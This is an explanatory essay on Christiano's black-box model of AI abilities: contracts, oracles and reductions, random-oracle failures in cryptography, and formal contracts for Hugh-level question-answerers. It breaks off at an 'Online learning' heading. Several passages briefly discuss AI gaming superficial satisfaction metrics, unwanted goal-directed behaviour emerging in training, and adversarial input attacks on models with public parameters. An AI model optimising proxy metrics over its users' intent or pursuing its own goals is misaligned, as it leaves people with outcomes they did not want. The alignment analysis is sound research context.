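# Modelling AI abilities as black boxes with contracts: AI-complete tasks and the limits of the model

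## The black-box model of AI abilities

The black-box model of AI abilities is a way to reason about what an AI system can do without considering how it does it. The model treats each ability, such as answering yes/no questions or learning a rule from examples, as a black box that a programmer can use only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Each box has a contract that states which inputs it accepts, what it returns and how good the result will be. Paul Christiano (2014) proposed the model in *The steering problem* to ask whether a programmer with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

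Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), chose to "model abilities as black boxes with well-defined contracts" so that concrete work could begin before the systems existed. He knew this was a simplification, and wrote that AI research actually produces a tangle of connected abilities with a great deal of internal structure and "no simple performance guarantees". He was most interested in black boxes for "AI-complete" tasks, where human-level performance on one task would let a programmer reach human level on a very wide range of others.

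### The steering problem

Most AI research tries to reproduce human abilities. Christiano asks what people would do with those abilities once they had them. This is hard to answer because nobody can say exactly what "be as useful as possible" means, and faster computers would not help. By contrast, researchers can say clearly what it means to predict or plan well, and a machine with unlimited computing power could already do both.

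Christiano gives the example of an AI system that runs an academic conference. The organisers could try to write down exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are so complex and varied that they might never finish. They could have the system imitate successful organisers. That would limit it to the level of the people it copies, and probably leave it below them, because a record of someone's choices does not convey the reasons for them. Or they could have it maximise their own satisfaction with the event, but then it would optimise for whatever their evaluation measures. A thorough evaluation takes a great deal of work, and a superficial one produces a conference tuned to superficial metrics. Delegating to a person who cares about the outcome is much easier, so Christiano uses a well-motivated human as his standard of comparison.

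"Human-level" is a loose term because people differ, so the model uses one reference person, called Hugh. A box is Hugh-level at a task if it does at least as well as Hugh by the task's own measure. Hugh has a reasonably powerful computer, so if the input is raw camera data, he can display it as a picture before judging it.

To compare usefulness, Christiano added another box, H, which simulates Hugh or consults him remotely and takes as long to run as the Hugh-level boxes. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a purpose X if every project that uses H to accomplish X can be efficiently converted into one that uses P instead. The converted project must not be much slower or more expensive, need much more human labour, or have significant extra side effects.

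Christiano offered two readings of "well-motivated". Under the simpler one, boxes at Hugh's level should yield a program as useful as Hugh, whoever the reference person Hugh is. The program must therefore improve whenever the boxes do, so a fixed imitation of one competent person is not enough. The other reading takes the phrase literally, to mean wanting the user's project to succeed. Christiano also imagined a box that runs any algorithm in a single time step, and so matches Hugh at every precisely stated task. Even with that box, he saw no immediately clear way to solve the steering problem.

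### Contracts

The idea of a contract comes from ordinary programming, and a sorting routine is one of the simplest examples. A program gives the routine any list of numbers, say 7, 3, 9, 3, and gets back 3, 3, 7, 9. The contract requires that the output contain the same items as the input, including repeats, and that the items be in order. Both requirements are necessary, because a routine that always returned an empty list would meet the one about order, and a routine that returned its input unchanged would meet the one about items. The contract does not specify the method. The routine may swap neighbours until nothing is out of place, or split the list and merge the sorted halves, and a program that relies only on the contract will get the same result. Someone can therefore replace the routine with a faster one without telling the people whose programs use it.

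In *Two big challenges in machine learning*, a set of conference slides, Léon Bottou (2015) linked the scale of modern engineering to this freedom to ignore detail. An engineer who builds a car does not design the thread of each screw, because standard screws have a known size and strength. A car has roughly 30,000 parts and an aeroplane 3 million, while a processor has 3 billion transistors. In Bottou's account, complexity is limited by how often engineers have to look inside a part, which happens less the closer the work is to logic. It never happens in mathematics, because people can use a theorem without going back over its proof.

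A correct sorting routine comes close to that standard because it sorts any data it receives. A trained image recogniser has only what Bottou called a "weak contract", a guarantee that no longer holds when the images don't resemble the test data.

### Oracles, reductions and NP-completeness

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, also uses black boxes, called oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any instance of some problem in a single step. Theorists use oracles to work out what else would become easy if that problem were easy. They do this with reductions, which are efficient procedures that solve one problem by querying a solver for another.

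Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a problem for which an oracle would be useful. A Meta employee has to find a clique of 300 Facebook users, which is a group who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to search them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

A small example shows how a reduction works. Suppose that in a group of five people, Ana, Ben and Cleo are all friends with each other, Cleo is also friends with Dev, and Dev is friends with Eve. A program must find three mutual friends using an oracle that only answers yes or no to the question "does this group contain three mutual friends?" The program first asks about all five people and gets a yes. It then asks about the group without Ana and gets a no, so Ana must be one of the three and the program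 keeps her. The same happens with Ben and Cleo. Without Dev the answer is still yes, so the program drops Dev, and then Eve in the same way. After six queries, only Ana, Ben and Cleo remain. For a group of any size, the program needs one query about the whole group and one more for each person.

The oracle could only report whether a trio existed, but a few lines of code used its answers to find the trio itself. The argument that the code works relies only on the oracle's contract, and it requires the contract to hold on every query. A single false yes at the second query would make the program discard Ana, who is in the only trio.

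Reductions also link problems that look different. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a group contains three people who are all strangers to each other. A program can swap friends and strangers in the data, then use a single query to ask the clique oracle whether the altered data contains three people who are all friends. For the five people above, the answer is no.

Finding 300 mutual friends looks hard, but checking a proposed 300 is easy, since a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP has an efficient reduction to it. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or y or not z" has some choice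 of true and false for its variables that satisfies every clause. Clique is also NP-complete, and Fortnow puts the number of such problems in the tens of thousands. Because they all reduce to each other, a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all.

Whether NP-complete problems have quick algorithms is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Fortnow believes that they have none, and doubts that he will live to see a proof. Many researchers had worked from a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c$ above zero. In October 2026 AI systems refuted it. Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log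 n})}$, whose exponent is a shrinking fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and that algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments.

The refutation is limited because a reduction can be efficient by the theorist's definition and still cancel all the gains from a better box. The new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a list of cities, even though that problem reduces to 3-SAT, because the reduction produces a formula with too many variables. If $n$ cities became $n^2$ variables, a running time with an exponent somewhat below $n^2$ would still be far worse than the roughly $2^n$ steps of the best direct method.

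### From NP-complete to AI-complete

The term "AI-complete" is modelled on NP-completeness. Just as a solver for 3-SAT can be used to solve any problem in NP, a box that performs an AI-complete task at human level can be used to do a very wide range of tasks that people can do. The analogy is loose because there is no exact rule for which tasks fall in that range, as there is for which problems are in NP. Christiano's document therefore uses the term as a description, with no theorem behind it. He narrowed it a little by considering, for the time being, only domains where performance has an unambiguous measure.

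Christiano's definition of usefulness follows the same pattern more closely. A commenter on *The Steering Problem* (2018), his abridged version of the 2014 document, asked why the definition refers to converting every project that uses H, and whether it would be enough that P can accomplish X. Christiano replied that computer scientists normally define "more useful than" in this way. A way to use P doesn't help someone who can't find it, but if projects that use H can be converted, anyone who has found a way to do X with H also has a way to do it with P. He added that the statement is meaningless without a requirement of efficiency, and the travelling salesman case shows why.

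In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow recalled that a proof of NP-completeness used to imply that one should give up on a problem. Good tools now solve or approximate many practical instances, and he treats the proof as a starting point for trying other approaches. Completeness links a problem to the hardest cases of other problems, but the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. The same could be true of a task labelled AI-complete.

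### Trained models

Today the black-box model has to describe trained models, which nobody writes line by line. In *Creating Software with Machine Learning*, Peter Norvig explains that the programmer no longer specifies each step, as in ordinary programming, and may not even know the steps. Instead, the machine computes a model from data. The simplest case is fitting a straight line to points on a graph, where training chooses the model's two parameters, the slope and height of the line. A large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, has billions of parameters or more, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well.

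A person uses such a model by giving it a prompt, such as a question or a set of instructions. The prompt, any documents that come with it and the conversation so far make up the context, which is the model's whole input. The model uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software then usually draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The output is therefore a sample, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, so it can change the model's behaviour on tasks the examples did not cover.

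Christiano's reservations clearly apply to a system like this. One set of parameters serves translation, arithmetic and programming, so the abilities are not separate boxes. Because nobody derived the parameters from a specification, there is usually no proof of what the model will return. According to Fortnow, people cannot understand how neural nets compute what they do, and can mostly only look at their input/output behaviour. That is roughly the position of someone with a black box, though a model's developer can also read and alter its parameters.

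### From 2014 to 2018

Christiano announced the 2014 document in a forum post, also titled *The steering problem*. He complained there that work on AI safety tends to move quickly from a broad, vague problem to a narrow, precise one, and that most of the opportunity for error lies in that move. He wanted a precise version of the broad problem. He acknowledged that his version left out the risk that developers might introduce unwanted goal-directed behaviour while building human-level abilities, either by accident or because it was the easiest route. The steering problem takes the boxes as given, so it does not cover how they were built. Christiano suspected that this remaining part depended on the particular techniques behind the AI, and that he could not state it precisely without further assumptions.

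In the document, he thought researchers would probably not reproduce human abilities within the next few decades. In the forum post, he considered what would follow if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could yield human-level AI, but called this assumption "very improbable". Twelve years later, a large language model, which is a deep learning system, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. What to build around such an ability has become a practical question sooner than he expected.

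The steering problem came to look easier to Christiano. In *The state of the steering problem*, a later, undated progress report, he had a reasonable candidate solution for a box that answers any precisely posed question as well as a human, but the solution was hard to test. For a box that learns from rewards, he had only a "superficially plausible" solution and little idea whether it would work.

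The abridged version appeared on the forum LessWrong on 13 November 2018, in a series about iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training AI systems with the help of weaker ones. It omitted the replies to objections and the survey of possible approaches, but kept the definitions of abilities, of Hugh and of usefulness almost word for word. It ended with a note that later posts in the series had superseded most of the 2014 document. One reader, Rafael Harth, could not see how the piece fitted the series, because the series was about training a system from the ground up and the steering problem starts with a system that is already trained. Another, Ben Pace, replied that it had given him the motivation for the whole line of research, which is that developers will be able to build AI systems that solve well-defined tasks, but being useful is not yet a well-defined task.

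## Deciding whether to model an ability as a black box

Modelling a trained system as a black box with a contract means ignoring its internal structure and relying on a guarantee that nobody has proved. This does no harm for some questions and lets work begin years earlier, but for others the researcher tacitly assumes the answer they were supposed to find.

### What the simplification gains

A programmer can design a program that uses a black box once someone has written the box's contract, whether or not the box exists. Christiano had no human-level question-answerer in 2014, but he could still ask what a program should do with one. *The steering problem* lists work he had already done this way: a formal definition of what a person would judge after reflection, an alternative to goal-directed behaviour, and some simple protocols for delegating to untrusted agents.

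A design that relies only on the contract also works with every system that meets it, just as a program that needs a sorted list still works when its sorting routine is replaced. This was valuable in 2014 because nobody knew which techniques would lead to human-level abilities, so a design tied to one technique could easily have been wasted.

The model also helps to find why a program fails. If a program for running a conference does badly with a real predictor, the predictor may be too weak, or the programmer may not have known what to ask it. If the programmer is still stuck with Christiano's box, which has unlimited computing power, weakness can't be the cause. The programmer most likely lacks a usable statement of what the organisers want.

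He gave six reasons for starting early. The problem might be hard, and it is better to learn that soon. Studying how to say exactly what one wants might improve people's understanding of AI. Researchers study prediction long before it has commercial uses, and could study steering equally early, so that useful systems keep pace with capable ones. Fields are difficult to scale up quickly, so a few people working for longer may get more done than many who start late. AI might also advance surprisingly quickly, and he pointed out that just 15 years was 20% of the history of modern computing. Finally, basic AI research was perhaps a thousand to ten thousand times larger than research bearing directly on steering, so a newcomer could make rapid progress.

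The argument from surprise has held up best, because it needed only a modest chance that his own forecast was too slow. The argument from neglect describes the field in 2014, so anyone who uses it now has to check whether it still holds. All six arguments are reasons to work early, but they don't show that the results can be trusted, which depends on how closely real abilities resemble the black boxes.

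### Two opposite objections

Christiano considered the objection that real AI abilities will be much easier to use than the simple ones people can define in advance, because real abilities are rich and messy. If so, the difficulty of steering an ideal question-answerer will go away by itself. He replied that nobody could clearly describe an ability that would make steering easy, other than exactly reproducing human behaviour. Describing another such ability would be the kind of progress he wanted.

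He allowed that people might discover what they want from machines only while getting machines to do it. Even then, he thought the steering problem would be a different view of the same difficulty and that researchers could study it in parallel. He could also imagine someone developing a human-level predictor without learning much about how to build useful systems. He therefore thought it unreasonable to be confident that the problem would vanish.

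Large language models make this objection stronger than it was in 2014. Christiano wrote that programs able to take instructions through shared human concepts would "greatly simplify or perhaps solve the steering problem". An organiser can now describe a conference to a language model in ordinary English and get a plan back, without defining what makes a conference good. This benefit came with the messy ability. But Christiano wanted instructions to have their intended meaning, which requires more than an agent that understands them well enough to earn a reward. He had no formal account of what that would involve.

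The systems now exist, but the definition is still missing. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, describe chatbots, classifiers and agents as an "AIOracle", which learns a model from data and then uses it to answer prompts. They conclude that neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition for general-purpose systems. In their example, a user asks for their next meeting and the system replies that it is the one following the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Their formal treatment simply assumes a test, written $\phi$, that returns true when a result is helpful and harmless. The objection is right that real systems are easier to use than Christiano's boxes, but the difficulty he found with the boxes remains.

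The opposite objection is that real abilities will be harder to work with than the boxes, or at least very different, because robust systems are easier to build from parts with clean, reliable functions. Christiano conceded most of this. He expected many solutions to be inapplicable and all of them to be incomplete. But he still thought the ideas would have some relevance, because some techniques should help with many versions of the problem, and comparing the versions would show what makes each one easy or hard.

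Christiano planned to start with strong contracts and make the problem harder in stages, by demanding more robust solutions, weakening the guarantees on the boxes or choosing less manageable abilities. He would use progress in AI to judge which changes were realistic. A researcher could begin with a question-answerer that is never predictably worse than Hugh, then allow it to be worse on some questions as long as it matches him on average, and then drop the guarantee for questions unlike those in its tests. One less manageable ability Christiano suggested was learning as well as a person who spends only 500 milliseconds on each example. At that level, a few simple functions no longer capture what people can do, and the way the boxes connect matters more.

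The plan is useful only if much of a design carries over from each step to the next. The program that found three mutual friends would fail at the first step because it needs every answer to be right. A researcher who had perfected it would have to start again with a different method. How often this happens with AI abilities depends partly on engineering, and the engineering evidence favours the objection that real abilities are harder.

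### Weak contracts in engineering

Standard parts let engineers ignore most but not all of the detail because, as Bottou put it, "abstractions leak". An engineer can usually work from the specification of an engine's cooling assembly, but its heat inertia can be complicated enough that someone has to look inside. Cost and weight also cause leaks, because all the parts share one budget for each.

Whether a contract is available depends on the task. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that a small-order perceptron, a simple kind of learning machine, cannot tell whether a shape is all in one piece. A short conventional algorithm can, and a programmer can prove it correct because "in one piece" has a mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition of what makes a drawing look like a mouse or a piece of cheese, so programmers must use rules of thumb or train a system on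 examples.

Contracts are weakest where people most need trained systems, which is a problem for the black-box model. Christiano's restriction to tasks with an unambiguous measure of performance only partly helps, because a standard like "at least as good as Hugh" lets people score answers after the fact but doesn't let them prove in advance that a system will score well.

Bottou illustrated what a weak contract means for a programmer with an imaginary product that "detects 1000 object categories with less than 1% errors", a figure that refers to one particular set of test pictures. A smart programmer can find an inventive use for a sorting routine and the program will work, but doing the same with the object recogniser makes the program fail, because the recogniser receives pictures unlike the test pictures and outputs nonsense. Collecting new data and retraining may or may not fix it.

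The contrast matters for AI-completeness. A program that uses a question-answerer to reach human level on a great many other tasks is an inventive use, because nobody will have tested most of its queries. Today's language models accept a far wider range of inputs than a recogniser from 2015, so fewer uses fall outside what they can handle, but a test score still covers only inputs that resemble the test.

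Contracts get weaker still when a module keeps learning while in use, because the rest of the program then affects what it learns. Bottou gave the example of a website that lists items in two positions. Its click model multiplies the effect of the position by the appeal of the item, and wrongly assumes that position matters equally in every context. Suppose the true position effects in one context are 0.8 for the top and 0.2 for the bottom, but the model uses a compromise of 0.7 and 0.3. Two items have true appeals of 0.12 and 0.10, and the worse one starts on top. It gets clicks at a rate of 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the model estimates its appeal as 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.114. The better item gets clicks at a rate of 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, so the model estimates its appeal as 0.024 / 0.3 = 0.08. The site therefore keeps the worse item on top, and retraining repeats the error. In a context where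 the true effects are 0.6 and 0.4, the same model swaps the two items every time it retrains.

Separate teams can cause the same kind of trouble without anyone making an obvious error. In another of his examples, a red team's code chooses recommendations and shows a few at random to test whether users like them. A blue team's code chooses fonts, detects that the random recommendations are mostly poor, and shows them in a smaller font. The red team then sees that its random choices attract few clicks and concludes that there is little left to discover. The site stops finding better recommendations, although each piece of code does what its team wanted.

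Bottou's remedy was to look for stronger contracts. Developers usually train for average accuracy, and he suggested measuring coverage instead, as in selective classification, where a system may decline to answer. On many websites, a few queries are very common and most are rare, so doubling the data adds little to average accuracy but increases the number of queries for which the system can learn the right answer. A box that answered only those queries would be more useful to a programmer than one with good average accuracy, because the program could do something else whenever the box declined.

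### The random oracle in cryptography

Cryptographers have modelled hash functions as ideal black boxes for more than thirty years, so there is a record of how well the practice works. A hash function is a short program that turns any data into a string that looks random and is very hard to trace back to the data. The ideal version, called a random oracle, returns truly random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated.

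Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, turned this into a method. The designer defines the task in a world where everyone, including attackers, can query the random oracle, then designs a protocol, proves it secure in that world and finally replaces the oracle with a hash function. The efficiency gains were large. One earlier encryption scheme with a proof of security needed a slow operation for every bit of the message, while theirs needed one for the whole message and some fast hashing. They stressed that the final replacement was a heuristic they trusted from experience. A hash function has a short description, so it cannot be truly random. They also required that neither the task nor the protocol depend on the particular hash function, but they left this condition informal.

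A protocol that is secure with a random oracle can become insecure when a real hash function replaces the oracle. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, give a simple example. For any hash function $f$, a designer can write a participant that sends a message $m$ to the oracle and reveals its secret if the answer equals $f(m)$. A random oracle will almost never return that value, but if $f$ replaces the oracle, the participant always reveals its secret. Picking the hash function at random from a large family after fixing the protocol does not solve the problem in general. Their main theorem shows that some signature and encryption schemes are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every function that could replace it. They called these schemes unnatural, but they could alter practically any scheme to give it the same defect.

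Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi disagreed about the implications and published three separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction. He contrasted it with the usual practice of treating networked computers as simple machines that each run one algorithm, which he considered sound because a protocol that is secure in that setting has some secure implementation. Goldreich would keep the oracle as a sanity check. He would reject a scheme that is insecure with the oracle, but would not treat passing the check as evidence that the real version is secure. Halevi thought the oracle was a very useful engineering tool. He preferred standards built on schemes proven secure with it to standards without such proofs, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks.

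For a long time, practical experience supported Halevi's view. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued in *The random oracle model* that there was no evidence that a proof's reliance on the oracle indicated a real weakness. They described attempts to avoid the oracle that had introduced weaknesses the original protocols didn't have.

Ten years later Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke a commercially available proof system. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains the background with a student who locks 100 homework answers in boxes and a professor who picks ten boxes at random to grade. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced the professor's choice with a hash of the locked answers, so the student can run the procedure alone and anyone can check it later. If the student changes an answer to suit the choice, the hash changes and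 so does the choice. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that this method is secure when the hash is replaced by a random oracle. Blockchains now use such proofs to check computations done by outside machines.

Modern versions prove claims about what a program outputs, and the person making the claim may be able to choose the program. The three researchers wrote a program that contains the hash function. Given its own hash as input, the program computes which of its steps the checker will inspect and makes those steps pass. The researchers could hide this code inside an ordinary grading program that still gave every student the right grade, and then "prove" that the program had output "correct" for wrong answers. The attack works whichever hash function the system uses.

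Nobody could carry out this attack against a true random oracle, because it has no code to copy into a program. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, trace the failure to the order of the security proof, which fixes the protocol before introducing the oracle. The program in the attack breaks the condition that Bellare and Rogaway stated informally 32 years earlier. A designer can also break this condition without malice, because some systems prove that another proof is valid, and the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that their programs must contain the hash function to do so.

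Experts disagree about the danger. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and does not expect it to lead to real-world breaks. Eylon Yogev told Quanta Magazine that he believed someone could easily use it to steal money. Polyhedra, the affected company, quickly issued a patch. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, so the problem affects more than one protocol. But *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols* (Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan, 2026) reports that several algebraic attacks on proofs using Poseidon, a popular hash function, produced no meaningful forgeries, even against a heavily simplified version of the function. The known failures mostly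 occur because the real function, unlike the ideal one, has code.

One of the repairs closely resembles Christiano's plan of weakening the box in stages. Arnon and Yogev moved to a less favorable ideal world, where the program under examination can also query the oracle. The standard Fiat-Shamir method is insecure there, as it is in practice. They then required the prover to solve a puzzle that takes more computation than the program can perform, and proved this version secure in the new world for three-message protocols. They warn that there may still be attacks their model doesn't capture.

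Cryptographers could make this repair because they had an exact definition of the ideal box and could find the difference that mattered. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a language model differs from a Hugh-level question-answerer. People also forget the warnings about an idealized model once using it becomes routine. When the Ethereum Foundation drafted a bounty for attacks on Fiat-Shamir proofs, Rothblum was startled to find that its cryptographers did not know about the counterexamples published decades earlier.

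### A test for using the model

The black-box model fits a question if the answer can't change when the box is replaced with another that meets the same contract but works in a completely different way. The contract then contains everything that matters to the question. Questions that pass this test include whether a perfect question-answerer would be enough to run a conference, which other tasks someone could perform by querying it, and whether a given design would go wrong even if every answer were right.

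A design that fails even with a perfect black box is usually worth dropping, just as Goldreich would drop a scheme that fails with a random oracle. An exception is a design that fails because the box is too good at its job. For example, a system that maximises a superficial satisfaction score may run a tolerable conference if it is mediocre at raising the score, but a terrible one if it is excellent at it.

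If replacing a system with a black box could change the answer to a question, the model assumes the answer. Two systems can have the same test scores but behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so a contract that specifies good performance on all inputs can't show whether a particular system performs that well. The model also can't show whether a system will behave the same way after testing, whether it has picked up goals during training, or whether fine-tuning it for one task will make it worse at another. Answering those questions requires evidence from the system itself, in some cases from its internal structure.

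The decision also requires checking what surrounds the box. The click model went wrong because its own choices shaped its later data, and the proof system failed because the program it was checking contained the hash function. Trained models have a similar weakness when attackers can get their parameters, as anyone can when the parameters are openly published. Villa and colleagues describe attacks that use this access to compute small, precise changes to an input that make the model give a wrong output. Here, the average error rate on ordinary inputs is the wrong contract to start from, because the attacker chooses the inputs.

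## Writing the contract for an ability

The contract for a sorting routine is short because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. A contract for an ability such as answering questions has to specify more: the language of the inputs, the form of the output, the measure of performance, the person to compare the box with, the inputs for which the guarantee holds, and the resources each query may use. Changing any one of these can make a system that met the contract fail it.

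### What the contract has to settle

A contract can take its inputs in English or in a more precise language. *The steering problem* gives "Will a third party win the US presidency in 2016?" as an example of the first and "Will this program output 1?" as an example of the second. English covers far more of what people want to know, but somebody must decide what counts as a third party before scoring the answer, a kind of decision the question about the program doesn't require. A contract can also restrict which inputs it covers. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, used ten problems that already had solutions of at most 12 pages, so a good score there is weak evidence about problems that need longer proofs.

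Christiano's question-answerer outputs a probability, which gives a program more information than a yes or no. The program might look for more evidence at 0.55 and act at 0.99. The contract could also let the box decline to answer. In October 2026, First Proof began deducting marks for wrong proofs to encourage systems to return nothing instead.

A common measure for probabilities is squared error, which Brier introduced in 1950. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, the error is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. If it stays dry, the error is 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster answers $q$. The expected error is

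$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when $q=p$, so the best strategy is to report the probability they believe. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this property strict propriety. Plain distance lacks it. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a distance of 0.42 if they answer 0.7 but only 0.30 if they answer 1, so a contract based on distance would reward overconfidence. The second term, $p(1-p)$, depends on how uncertain the event is, so a contract should compare the box and Hugh on the same questions.

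Hugh is one person, whereas Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, considers the best human at each task or the average of all humans. The choice of human comparison can reverse a verdict. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a forecasting tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. But on a leaderboard of individuals, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

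The contract should also specify when and how the reference person worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. "Parity" here means that the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the AI systems are at least as good. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline, and the institute lists the same caveat. Christiano's own contracts are similarly incomplete. He gave Hugh a computer for processing and displaying data but did not specify whether Hugh could use it to search the internet, which would matter a great deal for forecasts.

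Cost is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in a score. In First Proof's October test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Whether the two extra proofs were worth another $1,852 depends on the user, but under a contract with no cost limit, ProofCouncil is the better box.

The last part of the contract to specify is which inputs the guarantee covers. This choice differs across Christiano's three main examples, and it causes most of the difficulty in turning them into formulas.

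### Boolean question-answering

A question-answerer takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. Christiano calls it Hugh-level if it "never makes judgments predictably worse than Hugh's". The word "predictably" allows for judgments that turn out worse through bad luck. If the box gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, Hugh gives it 0.6, and it lands heads, Hugh's squared error is smaller (0.16 against 0.25). Nobody could have predicted this, and over many tosses the box's average error would be slightly smaller than Hugh's.

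The box does break the contract if somebody can describe, before the answers are known, a kind of question on which Hugh will do better. Let $b(s)$ and $h(s)$ be the probabilities that the box and Hugh give to a statement $s$, and let $y$ be 1 if it turns out true and 0 if not. Let $G$ be a collection of groups of statements that someone can pick out in advance. One way to write the contract is

$$E[(b(s)-y)^2 \mid s \in g] \;\le\; E[(h(s)-y)^2 \mid s \in g] \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } G.$$

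The left side is the box's average error on the group and the right side is Hugh's. An average contract is the special case where $G$ has only one group, which contains all the statements.

Suppose the box and Hugh each answer 100 questions, ten of them medical, with these mean squared errors:

| Questions | Number | Box | Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Medical | 10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
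| Other | 90 | 0.156 | 0.206 |

These figures should be read as long-run averages, because ten questions would prove little. The box meets the average contract but breaks the "never predictably worse" one, because anyone can recognise a medical question before knowing the answer. On those questions the box does worse than someone who always says 0.5. A program could use this to send the medical questions to Hugh and the rest to the box, which would reduce its average error to 0.155.

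The average error also depends on the mix of questions. If more than one question in six is medical, Hugh has the lower average error. If half the questions are medical, the box's average error is 0.278 and Hugh's is 0.178. A programmer who relies on the 0.18 figure to build a medical tool will therefore get a much worse component than the contract seemed to describe, even though the figure was correct.

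Christiano did not specify who does the predicting, although the strength of the contract depends on it. If $G$ contains only broad subjects such as medicine and sport, a box can meet the contract and still have narrow weaknesses. If $G$ contains every individual statement, the box must match Hugh's expected error on each one. A reasonable compromise is to include every group that a person could describe in a sentence or a short program could pick out.

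Learning theorists arrived at nearly the same condition through work on fairness, where a model with good overall accuracy may perform badly on a minority group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, compare a predictor with a class of benchmark predictors. On every group, the predictor's loss must not be much larger than that of the best benchmark for that group. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, use an allowance, $\epsilon$, for how much larger the loss may be. If Hugh is the only benchmark and $\epsilon$ is zero, their condition becomes the one above. The condition is harder to meet with more benchmarks, because the best predictor for one group may be poor on another, and a single box has to do nearly as well as the best benchmark on every group.

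Their work also shows what such a guarantee costs in data. According to Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, a learner can keep its excess loss on each group to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|F|\,|G|)}{n\,P(g)}},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of benchmarks, $|G|$ the number of groups, $n$ the number of training examples and $P(g)$ the share of examples that fall in group $g$. Extra groups are cheap. With a single benchmark, going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises the bound by about 41%. Rare groups are expensive, since the bound for a group with 1% of the examples is ten times the bound for all of them together. A contract can therefore list a great many kinds of question, but it can't be equally strict about the unusual ones unless someone collects far more data.

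Real systems show the same pattern as the medical questions. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared eight image classifiers with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the difference between the radiologists and the classifiers was not statistically significant. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight classifiers reported a collapse, so they cleared none of these patients. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group who had no collapse, while still finding 84.0% of those who did. A hospital can pick out this group in advance by checking whether all the classifiers report a collapse.

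Whether the classifiers broke a Hugh-level contract still depends on the measure and on which radiologist stands in for Hugh. Alur and his co-authors used a correlation between prediction and outcome, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer, and all three radiologists did better than that. On plain accuracy, the classifiers did slightly worse than two of the radiologists and better than the third. The published percentages fit 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without, so the classifiers were right for 106 of the 148, while two of the radiologists were right for 107 and the third for 97.

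### Online learning

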